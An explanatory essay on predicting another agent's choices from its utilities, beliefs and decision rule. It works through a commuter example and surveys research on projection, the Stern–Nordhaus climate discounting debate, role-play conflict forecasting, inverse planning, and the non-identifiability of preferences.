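# Predicting another agent's actions from its values and beliefs

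## How a forecast of another agent's choice is built

Decision theory, game theory, the philosophy of mind and research on artificial intelligence all study how to predict what another agent will do. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a company, an animal or a program. People often make these predictions without noticing, for instance when they step into a road because they expect a driver who has seen them to stop. A forecaster usually starts with what the agent wants and what it thinks is true, then works out which option would look best to it. This method works very well in some cases and badly in others, and agents that care mostly about distant outcomes are among the harder cases.

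In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) named this method the intentional strategy. The forecaster treats whatever she is predicting as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. He admits that this credits people with somewhat too much, since they forget things, and that it leaves out their false beliefs. For rationality, he starts by assuming the ideal and revises downward as the case requires.

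### The calculation

The formal version needs numbers. An agent's values, or utility function, are the numbers that represent how much it wants each possible outcome. Its beliefs, or world model, are the probabilities it gives to the outcomes of each action, along with the model that yields them. A decision rule is the procedure that turns values and beliefs into a choice. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average:

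$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The forecaster lists the agent's options. For each option A, the forecaster multiplies U(o), the agent's utility for outcome o, by P_A(o), the probability the agent gives that outcome if it does A, and adds up the results for all outcomes. The forecaster then predicts that the agent will choose the option with the highest total.

A commuter can go to work by bus or by taxi. The bus is free but late with probability p. The taxi costs 3 and is always on time. Arriving on time is worth v to him, in the same units as the fare, and arriving late is worth nothing. The taxi gives him v − 3 for certain, and the bus gives him (1 − p)v on average. The taxi is worth vp − 3 more to him than the bus, so he takes it when vp exceeds 3.

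Suppose his v is 10 and his p is 0.2. Then vp is 2 and he takes the bus. His margin, the difference in expected utility between his best option and the next best, is 1.

A forecaster who knows both v and p is certain that the agent will take the bus. If she knows only that v is 10 and spreads her probability for p evenly from 0 to 1, she gives the taxi a 70% chance, because the agent will take it whenever p is above 0.3. If she knows only that p is 0.2 and spreads her probability for v evenly from 0 to 20, she gives the taxi a 25% chance, because v must be above 15 for the agent to take it. If she knows neither and uses the same even spreads, she gives the taxi a chance of about 57%.

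The forecaster who learned v did worse than the one who learned nothing, because she raised her forecast from 57% to 70% for an option that the commuter then turned down. Learning v still improves her forecasts on average if her spread over p accurately reflects commuters in general, but learning v without knowing p can make her forecast for a single commuter worse.

A forecaster also has to know how much more the agent wants one outcome than another, not just the order in which it ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If being dry and unburdened is worth 10, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the three values are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking is the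 same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

Timing affects the forecast through the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. Suppose a different commuter has a v of 20 and a p of 0.2, so that vp is 4, and that he pays the fare today but gets the reward for punctuality some months later. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a two-month delay reduces the 4 to 3.24 and he still takes the taxi, but a three-month delay reduces it to about 2.9 and he takes the bus. An agent with a discount factor close to 1 gives distant outcomes nearly full weight, and those tend to be the hardest for a forecaster to work out.

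### Where the certainty can fail

The forecaster was right to be certain of the bus only because it also had the right decision rule. *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, a 1995 computer science paper by Brafman and Tennenholtz, treats the decision rule as a separate part of the model, alongside beliefs and utilities. One of its examples is maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. The commuter's worst case on the bus is arriving late, worth 0, and his worst case in the taxi is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A maximin commuter with the same values and beliefs therefore takes the taxi, and a forecaster who assumed he was maximizing expected utility would wrongly predict the bus with certainty.

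According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory is an account of how people should choose, and in many situations it wrongly predicts what they do choose. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how programs predict other agents, lists further assumptions that forecasters make, often without stating them. They may assume that the agent always does the same thing after the same history, which rules out mistakes and deliberate randomising; that its behaviour stays fixed while they study it; and that they know which factors it takes into account. If the commuter also hates standing in the rain, and nothing in the forecaster's data reveals this, estimating v and p more carefully won't correct the forecast.

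Beliefs also change while the agent is acting. Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate this with a robot looking for a can at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can only from two metres away. An observer sees it take a path that makes sense if the can is at A or B. If the robot had believed the can was at one particular place, it would have headed straight there, and if it had considered all three places possible, a route up the middle would have been better. So the observer ascribes to it the belief "A or B" and predicts that it will keep going until it can see which is right. If the can turns out to be at B, the observer narrows the ascribed belief to B and predicts that the robot will turn towards it.

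That second prediction needs a rule for how the agent's beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose a modest one, in which the agent keeps only the possibilities it already took seriously that fit what it has just observed. They prove that if an observer can ascribe beliefs to the agent at the start, and again whenever an observation rules out everything it took seriously, then she can ascribe beliefs that obey the rule throughout. In their model, a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities, so it is cruder than the commuter's p. They treat the ascribed beliefs as an abstraction that a forecaster builds from behaviour and background knowledge, and don't claim that the robot has anything resembling a belief inside it.

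The commuter's choice also depends on what he learns before he makes it. If a display at the stop shows that the bus is stuck in traffic, his p rises to 0.9 and he hails a taxi. Someone predicting at breakfast what he will choose therefore has to predict what he will learn by then.

### Knowing the other's values and beliefs, and sharing them

The v and p in the calculation are the commuter's own. Suppose the forecaster has records showing that the bus is late half the time, but the commuter still thinks it is late one time in five. If she uses her own estimate, she gets 10 × 0.5 = 5 and predicts that he will take the taxi. He takes the bus instead, because his choice depends on his estimate, even though hers is more accurate.

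She also needn't resemble him. Even if she doesn't care at all about punctuality and is sure that the bus is never late, she can confidently predict that he will take the taxi if she knows that his v is 10 and his p is 0.5. A forecaster who shares both of his numbers but doesn't know that she does can predict his choice no better than any other stranger. Sharing his values and beliefs helps when she knows that she shares them, because she can then easily learn his by checking her own.

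Economists commonly make an assumption that justifies this shortcut for beliefs. The common prior assumption is that agents with the same information would hold the same beliefs, so every difference of opinion comes from a difference in what people have seen. Under this assumption, a forecaster who has read the same timetable and waited at the same stops as the commuter can use her own p for his. If he has seen something that she hasn't, she can attribute the difference in their beliefs to that, but she still has to find out how large the difference is.

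It is disputed whether the assumption is reasonable. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that utilities are personal but resist personal probabilities, when the theory most of them start from derives both separately for each decision maker. Hanson (2006) reports that the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, and that Morris, among others, was not convinced. Hanson himself argues that agents must have the same priors if they reason by probability theory and agree enough about where their priors came from. A forecaster is probably safer using her own beliefs in place of the other agent's than using her own values, but the other agent's beliefs may still differ from hers.

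A forecaster needs less precision when the margin between the agent's best two options is larger. If her estimate of each option's expected utility is off by at most e, her forecast is right whenever the margin is greater than 2e. For the commuter with v at 10, if his p is 0.9, the taxi's expected utility is higher by 6, and a forecaster who knows his v can put his p anywhere above 0.3 and still be right. If his p is 0.31, the taxi's expected utility is higher by only 0.1, and a forecaster who guesses 0.29 gets the choice wrong. The margin is in the agent's own units, so it is large or small only relative to the forecaster's error on the same scale. When the best two options tie, maximising expected utility permits either, so the calculation can't predict which one the agent will choose.

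Dennett points to the same contrast in chess. Sometimes a move is forced, meaning that it is clearly the best one available (usually the least bad), and an opponent can predict it. In most positions, perhaps half a dozen moves are reasonable, and the strategy can't single out one, but it still rules out the great majority of legal moves.

### Acts, kinds of act and outcomes

A forecaster can try to predict the act itself, or make a less exact prediction of only the kind of act or only the outcome. The programs Albrecht and Stone survey have a similar range of targets. Some predict the next action, others a class of behaviour such as "defensive" or "aggressive", and others the agent's goals or plans.

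An agent is always at least as likely to perform some act of a given kind as to perform any particular act of that kind. In Dennett's example, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases and sales from his beliefs and desires, but one can be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today. Similarly, a forecaster may be sure that the commuter will pay for a car but have no idea which firm he will call.

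Predicting an outcome works differently, because an agent can change its route to reach the same end. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, compares Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way round or over it. Someone who knows his goal can therefore predict where he will end up without knowing how he will get there. Dennett gives another example, in which a woman on the telephone learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will pull into the drive with two people and a bottle of wine, without knowing anything about the traffic or the shop.

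The forecaster who knows that v is 10 but has no idea about p gives 70% to the commuter taking the taxi. If his p is accurate, she should give 95.5% to his arriving on time. He takes the taxi whenever p is above 0.3, and then he is always on time. He takes the bus only when p is below 0.3, and then he is late 15% of the time on average. She can be more confident about his arriving on time than about which option he will take, because he avoids the bus when p is high.

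A forecaster can also be more certain of the act than of its outcome. One who knows both that v is 10 and that p is 0.2 is certain that the commuter will take the bus, but only 80% confident that he will be on time. The act depends on what the commuter believes, whether or not it is true, while the outcome also depends on whether he is right. If he thinks the bus is late one time in five and it is really late three times in five, it is still correct to predict that he will take the bus, but no longer that he will be on time.

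### The combinations

How hard it is to forecast an agent's choice depends on how the agent compares with the forecaster. The two may have the same or different values and the same or different beliefs, and the agent may reason about as well as the forecaster or better, which gives eight cases.

If the two reason equally well and have the same values and beliefs, and she knows this, she can predict his choice by asking herself what she would do. If only their beliefs differ, she needs the commuter's p, which she may be able to work out from what he has seen. If only their values differ, she needs his v, which she can't learn from shared evidence about buses. If both differ, she needs both numbers, and more than one pair may fit his behaviour.

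If two agents are both capable, the case to expect is that they have similar beliefs but different values. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will tend to make similar predictions, since there is only one world to check them against, but that minds that are extremely good at getting what they want may want quite different things. That seems right for questions that both agents can check, though the tendency to agree must be weaker on questions that nobody can check for decades.

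The first step, listing the agent's options, is harder when the agent reasons better than the forecaster. The forecaster may list only "bus" and "taxi", while the agent arranges a lift with a neighbour. She can't work out the expected utility of an option that hasn't occurred to her, though she may still correctly predict that he will arrive on time. If he is also forecasting her choice, his probabilities depend partly on what she will do, so she can't fill them in until she has settled her own choice.

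## Predicting others by using one's own judgement

A forecaster can most easily predict someone's choice by asking what she would do in his place, then correcting for any known differences between them. She doesn't have to write down any utilities or probabilities. Psychologists call the first step projection. The method is useful when she can't ask the agent what he will do, or wouldn't trust his answer. It tends to work when she is typical of the people she is predicting, or knows exactly where she differs from them, and to fail when the decision results from a dispute among several people.

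### What one's own choice is worth as evidence

Psychologists long treated projection as a mistake. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, found in four studies that people tend to think a response is more common if they would give it themselves. This looks irrational, because one person is a tiny sample, and because if people who choose differently also disagree about how common each choice is, some of them must be wrong.

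In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes went back to the same data and argued that people were right to count their own choices as evidence. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports his conclusion that even a sample of one should substantially affect the estimate.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose the members of some population choose between A and B, and a share q of them choose A. The forecaster belongs to this population but has no idea what q is, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. At this point she gives a stranger a 1/2 chance of choosing A. Then she notices that she would choose A herself, which is more likely if q is high. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, tells her to weight each value of q by the chance that it would have produced her own choice, and that chance is q itself. Her new probability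 that the stranger chooses A is

$$P(\text{he chooses A} \mid \text{she chooses A}) = \frac{\int_0^1 q \cdot q \, dq}{\int_0^1 q \, dq} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, someone who would choose B gives the stranger a 2/3 chance of choosing B. The two forecasters disagree because they had different evidence, so neither has reasoned badly, even though at least one of their estimates is inaccurate.

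The answer is 2/3 only because she initially knew nothing about q. In general, her own choice of A raises her probability for the stranger by the variance of her estimate of q divided by its mean. For the even spread, that is 1/12 divided by 1/2, or 1/6, which raises her probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If she already knows from a reliable survey that 30% of people choose A, the variance is close to zero and her own choice should barely change her prediction.

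Her own choice is also no stronger evidence than anyone else's. If she starts from the even spread and knows the choices of n people, including herself, and k of them chose A, the chance that the next person chooses A is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose she has seen 20 strangers all choose B. She should then estimate the chance that the next person chooses A at about 4% if she would choose B herself, or about 9% if she would choose A.

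### When projection helps and when it hurts

Projection, or predicting that others will choose as you do, is more accurate for people whose choices are common than for people whose choices are rare. If 70% of a population choose A and the rest choose B, a member who chooses A and projects is right about a stranger 70% of the time, while one who chooses B and projects is right only 30% of the time. Across the whole population, projectors are right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. With two options, projection is on average more accurate than a coin toss unless the population divides evenly, when the two are equally accurate. Someone who knew that A was more popular could predict A every time and be right 70% of the time.

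Over many questions, most people hold the majority view more often than not. Krueger and Clement give an example with four actors, two of whom 70% of film-goers like and two of whom only 30% like. If liking one actor is unrelated to liking another, about 65% of film-goers are in the majority on at least three of the four, and only 8% are in the majority on one or none. A film-goer who doesn't know which of her tastes are unusual does best to assume that she is in the majority on all four. Krueger and Clement credit a 1987 paper by Hoch with the general point that people who project their own views onto others tend to be better at judging which views are more common.

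People seem to project their own views onto others too much. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, and later asked them what percentage of adults would agree. On all 40 statements, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't, though the gap was statistically significant for only 19. These gaps alone could come from sound reasoning, with each student treating their own answer as a sample of one. But the students also tended to overestimate agreement, relative to the true figures, on the statements they had endorsed. The correlation between endorsing a statement and overestimating agreement with it averaged 0.16, which is small, but sound reasoning shouldn't produce it.

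Krueger and Clement then tried to remove the error. They warned one group of students about it, showed another group the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this measurably reduced the error. In a second experiment, people's estimates depended more on their own response than on another person's, although each was a single observation. In a third experiment, people still gave too much weight to their own responses after learning that 20 randomly chosen others had all responded the same way. A forecaster probably does best to rely on her own choice when she knows little else about the population, and to give it very little weight once she has seen how a few dozen other people chose.

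### Changing one value and keeping the rest

A forecaster can also use her own judgement to predict someone who wants something different, if she can change that one value and leave the rest of her reasoning alone. A dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus is a good test of this. The Stern Review, a study that Stern led and the British government published in 2006, called for urgent, sharp cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. Nordhaus favoured modest cuts at first and much larger ones later. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he traced the disagreement mainly to the social discount rate, the annual rate at which a society reduces the weight it gives to the welfare of later generations.

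The Review set this rate at 0.1% a year. Nordhaus started at 3% and let the rate fall slowly to about 1% over 300 years. Rates of 0.1% and 3% correspond to annual discount factors of about 0.999 and 0.97, and the small difference compounds over time. At a constant 3%, welfare a century from now gets about 5% of the weight of welfare today, compared with about 90% at 0.1%.

Nordhaus put the Review's discount rate into DICE, a model he had built in the early 1990s. He did this instead of analysing the Review's own model, which he thought outsiders would find almost impossible to understand in detail. DICE links economic growth, emissions, warming and the damage from warming, and calculates the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the highest total of discounted welfare. It also calculates the carbon price at which the cost of cutting emissions a little further equals the damage this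 would prevent.

| | Social discount rate | Curvature | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's preferred policy | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 |
| DICE with the Review's rate | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| DICE with the Review's rate, recalibrated | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |
| The Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |

Nordhaus's preferred policy would cut global emissions by 6% in 2005, 14% in 2050 and 25% in 2100. With the Review's discount rate, the optimal cut in the same model was 50% by 2015. Nordhaus could therefore reproduce the deep, early cuts he rejected by changing one number in a model he trusted.

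He got the kind of policy right but not the exact price, since $159 is about half of $311. He couldn't identify the reason for the gap because the two models differ. He noted that results become extremely sensitive to other assumptions when the discount rate is near zero, which is part of why agents who hardly discount the future are hard to predict. He was also explaining a recommendation he had already read, which is easier than forecasting one.

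The third row of the table is a warning about correcting for only one difference in values. Curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the kind of growth model that both sides used, and with a constant population, the return on capital r depends on the discount rate ρ, the curvature α and the growth rate of consumption per person g:

$$r = \rho + \alpha g$$

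Nordhaus took the return r to be about 5% and growth g to be about 2%. For the equation to hold with a curvature of 1, the discount rate has to be 3%, his starting value. With a discount rate near zero, the curvature has to be about 2.5, and he found that 2.25 fitted in the full model. The Review combined a near-zero discount rate with a curvature of 1, which at 2% growth implies a return of only 2.1%. Nordhaus considered this inconsistent with market evidence.

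Suppose a forecaster had known Stern's discount rate but not his curvature, and had assumed the curvature that fits market returns. She would have predicted a carbon price of $19.55, about one sixteenth of the Review's figure. Even with the right discount rate, which was the main subject of the debate, she would have wrongly predicted that Stern would agree with Nordhaus.

A forecaster who uses a written model can also reach conclusions she would otherwise reject. Nordhaus imagined a small flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that the Review's assumptions would justify a single payment today of 15% of the world's annual consumption, or about $7 trillion, to remove it. He called this absurd. A forecaster who had only asked herself what seemed reasonable, with a little more concern for the future, would probably have chosen a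 much smaller payment.

The substitution worked as well as it did because the two economists had similar models. Nordhaus describes the analytical structure of DICE as identical to the Review's, so he could leave most of his own beliefs in place. He did think the Review assumed unusually high damage from warming, and this difference in beliefs might account for some of the remaining gap. In 2015, Simon Dietz and Stern argued that the model mattered too, because DICE itself supports strong controls once it accounts more fully for the effect of warming on growth, damage that rises steeply with temperature, and climate risk. If they are right, someone who attributed the whole dispute to discounting would wrongly expect Stern to favour modest cuts if he accepted Nordhaus's discount rate.

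### Imagining the other side of a conflict

Stern could decide what to recommend without bargaining with Nordhaus, but in a strike or a takeover battle, each side's actions depend on what the other does first. A common piece of advice for predicting an opponent in such a conflict is to stand in his shoes, which amounts to projection with a correction for his position and aims.

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) used nine conflicts to test whether thinking about how the people involved would see the situation helps to predict their decisions. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to do this before making their predictions. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing at random from the list of possible decisions. When groups of novices acted out the roles and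 dealt with one another face to face, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how the acting worked in an earlier study. Everyone read the same short account of a real dispute and the same list of possible decisions. For a nurses' pay dispute, Green put students into groups of five, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character, arranged meetings and bargained until they settled or ran out of time. The result matched the real agreement in 18 of 22 groups.

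Green also recruited experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. He asked 77 people at talks and conferences how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for students acting out the roles and 30% for students using their own judgement. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight conflicts, shown below as percentages of correct forecasts.

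| Conflict | Chance | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students acting the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
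| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that specialists in conflict, industrial relations and forecasting did little better than students, averaging 32% correct against 29%. They also asked some students to imagine 100 similar conflicts and say in how many of them each decision would occur. Both versions of the question produced 33% correct answers.

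### Objections to the experiments

Eight conflicts are not many, and Green chose them himself. In published comments on his first study, Erev and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. In response, Green added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast: the takeover, the pay-grade dispute and the water dispute. The game theorists did better on these three, averaging 39% compared with 26% on the first five, but the role-players got 63%.

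The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Groups knowing more than individuals can't fully explain the role-players' advantage either. The game theorists' most popular answer was right in three of the eight conflicts, compared with seven for the role-players' most popular answer.

A more serious objection is that the experiments may not have tested game theory. Green found no evidence that the experts had built formal models, and in the first study the experts reported spending less than 40 minutes per conflict on average. He wondered why they wouldn't have built models if models would have helped, but they were busy volunteers with little time to do so. His results are better evidence about what experts can work out in their heads than about what a careful model could predict. Green also admits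 that, for most of the conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the outcome was known. A forecaster would have to list them in advance and might leave out the one that is eventually made.

Reviewers also worried that the researchers expected role-playing to do best and might have influenced the participants. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied that people in experiments care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter, and that the game theorists had every reason to try hard because they had given their names. But Armstrong wasn't neutral, since he had written some of the conflict descriptions, had promised Green that the journal would accept the first study if he dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns, and went on to publish with him. Armstrong himself called for a replication by someone who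 thinks game theory might have some advantages.

### What imagining leaves out

The students who acted out the roles weren't nurses, steel executives or heads of state, and mostly had no special knowledge of the disputes, so shared values with the real participants don't explain their success. Reading descriptions of the roles doesn't explain it alone, either. Green cites an earlier experiment by Armstrong and Hutcherson in which people forecasting alone didn't become more accurate when given those descriptions.

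Unlike the solitary forecasters, the people in the groups interacted with each other. Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts are too complex to think through realistically, because the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. For example, a union negotiator may begin the day willing to settle for 3% and end it refusing 5% because of something a manager said. A forecaster who imagines the negotiator's position at the start cannot know about that remark. A role-playing group may not produce the same remark, but its members do respond to what the others say.

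People who try to imagine the whole exchange also tend to treat their best guess about each stage as certain. Suppose a forecaster predicts four moves in a row, and each has a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The chance that the whole sequence is right is 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24%. If she treats each move as settled before predicting the next, she may feel about 70% sure of a sequence that is probably wrong.

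Taking a side also changes what people believe. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants read the same material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. The researchers had told half of them beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and the other half that they would represent the defendant. Each group interpreted the material in its own favour, and their estimates diverged. A forecaster judges what is fair as an outsider to the dispute, and she may not realise how far each party's beliefs have moved.

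Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the managers of competing firms before the government split up the rest of the country's generating industry in 1999. They ignored the results because they were so different from their own judgement of how the firms would and should behave. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened. This is one person's recollection, and companies probably talk less about the role-plays that misled them.

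Green's first study included one more case, which he and Armstrong left out of the later averages. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product, and the opposing consumers took no part in the decision. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, the role-players 76%, and students judging alone 34%. Armstrong argued for dropping the case because it didn't involve interaction between opposing parties. That is reasonable, but he made the change after seeing the results, and it affects one of the conclusions. With the case added back to the eight in the table, the game theorists average 37% and the students judging alone 31%, so the experts do have a modest advantage. It is also the only case in which the role-players did worse than the game theorists, and the only one in which the agent had no opponent to respond to.

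## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

A forecaster who doesn't resemble an agent, and can't act out its situation, can still study what it has done before. If the commuter takes a taxi every morning, his choices are some evidence of how much he values punctuality and how often he expects the bus to be late. To infer both, the forecaster has to work backwards through the expected-utility calculation, from his choices to the values and beliefs that produced them. More than one combination of values and beliefs usually fits the same choices, and different combinations can lead to different forecasts once circumstances change.

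### Inverse planning

Psychologists call this reverse calculation inverse planning. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people use something like it to understand one another. The forecaster lists candidate combinations of goals and beliefs and gives each a starting probability. She works out what an agent with each combination would probably do, then uses Bayes's rule to update the probabilities, favouring the candidates that made the observed acts more likely. To forecast the next act, she works out how likely it is under each candidate and averages the results, weighted by the updated probabilities.

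The method has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single slip by the agent would eliminate the correct candidate. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent usually picks the best option but sometimes picks a worse one, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(A)}}{\sum_{B} e^{\beta\,EU(B)}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost never errs.

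Suppose the forecaster considers three kinds of commuter, thinks them equally likely, and sets β to 1. The taxi still costs 3, so its advantage over the bus is vp − 3. She then sees the commuter take a taxi once.

| v | p | Taxi's advantage | Chance of taking the taxi | Weight after one taxi ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 73% | 42% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 73% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.2 | −1 | 27% | 16% |

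Before the ride, she gave the taxi a 58% chance. After it, her forecast of a taxi the next morning is 66%, and after ten taxi rides in a row it is 73%. By then she has almost ruled out the commuter with v = 10 and p = 0.2. The other two candidates have equal weight and will stay equal however many taxi rides she watches.

### An experiment with food trucks

In the 2009 models, the agent could see its whole environment, so the observer had to infer only its goal. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can infer goals and beliefs together. Sixteen participants watched animations of a student leaving his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes came to campus, but there were only two parking spots, and a building could hide the far one from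 view.

In one animation, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and goes round the building. He finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, even though no Mexican truck appeared in the animation. They also judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

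For each animation, participants rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot. The researchers compared the average ratings with the output of an inverse-planning model, two versions of the model with a part removed, and a rule that used only the direction the student moved. The table gives the correlations across 73 scenarios.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
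|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumed the student's beliefs were true failed to match people's judgements of his beliefs, as expected, but it also did worse than the full model on his desires. If he preferred Korean food and already knew that the Lebanese truck was in the far spot, he would have had no reason to walk round the building. The movement rule did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten separate weights to the ratings.

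The model's fit is in some respects weaker than the correlations suggest. The researchers left out five of their 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the results apply only to agents who behave fairly sensibly. The high correlation for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, and the model explained practically none of the small variation within each type. More importantly for forecasting, the student was a moving triangle with no real desires or beliefs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people reason roughly as the model does, but it can't show how often they are right about real people.

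People also seem to keep track of what an agent could have seen. In *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, Tauber and Steyvers (2011) showed 28 students animations with a cop, a robber and some loot, and asked whether the moving figure was the cop or the robber. When the moving figure had a clear view of the other figure, looked at it and then moved towards it, nearly everyone answered "cop". When a closed door separated the two figures, the same movement left people unsure. Models that calculated what the moving figure could see matched the students' answers better than a model in which it knew everything.

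Tauber and Steyvers told participants in advance what cops and robbers want, because an observer who has to infer several goals and their order of importance may find that more than one combination explains the behaviour.

### When several explanations fit

Evidence identifies an agent's values and beliefs if it rules out all but one set of them. Taxi rides can't distinguish a commuter with v = 10 and p = 0.4 from one with v = 20 and p = 0.2, because vp is 4 for both. Suppose the bus company publishes reliable figures showing that the bus is late 20% of the time, and the commuter believes them. If his v is 10, vp falls from 4 to 2 and he switches to the bus. If his v is 20, vp stays at 4 and he keeps taking the taxi. With β at 1, the forecaster's probability that he takes a taxi drops from 73% to 50%, even after months of watching him take one every day.

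Watching him at different fares doesn't help either, because he prefers the taxi whenever the fare is below vp, and vp is 4 for both candidates. After a hundred different fares, she could know that vp is 4 but still not know v or p. She would learn much more on a day when the bus company cancels the service. Then he will certainly be late without a taxi, whatever he used to believe about the bus. If the taxi costs 15 that day, he will take it if v is 20 but not if v is 10. She can then divide 4 by v to get p.

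The economist Charles Manski pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that, in general, people's choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, even if researchers assume that people maximise expected utility. Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that people have particular expectations, such as accurate ones. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of their preferences will be wrong too. A researcher who knows that the bus is late 20% of the time, and assumes that the commuter knows it, will conclude from the commuter's taxi rides that his v is above 15. But his v may be only 10 if he overestimates how often the bus is late.

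Some ambiguity remains even when the agent's beliefs are known. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an agent behaves optimally and that an observer knows how the environment works and has a complete description of the agent's behaviour in it. Many sets of values still fit the behaviour. Complete indifference always does, because if every outcome is worth the same, anything the agent does is optimal. For a commuter whose p is known to be 0.5, regular taxi rides are consistent with any v above 6. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the values under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer, but there is no particular reason to think the answer is right. For the commuter, it favours the largest v the forecaster is willing to consider.

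### When the decision rule is unknown

Both of these results assume a given decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and proved that any set of values is then compatible with any behaviour. For any values, there is a decision rule that does not depend on those values and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

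Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't let the forecaster rule out contrived ones like this rule. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that the contrived explanations are among the simplest. The forecaster also can't use simplicity to separate an explanation from its mirror image. A commuter who likes punctuality, dislikes paying and picks the best option behaves exactly like one who dislikes punctuality, likes paying and picks the worst option. These two explanations are almost equally simple, because the program for the second needs little more than two extra minus signs.

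They also argue that the explanation most people would consider sensible is more complicated than the contrived ones, because it has to specify all the ways people are biased. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The results also depend on measuring program length in a reasonable computer language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

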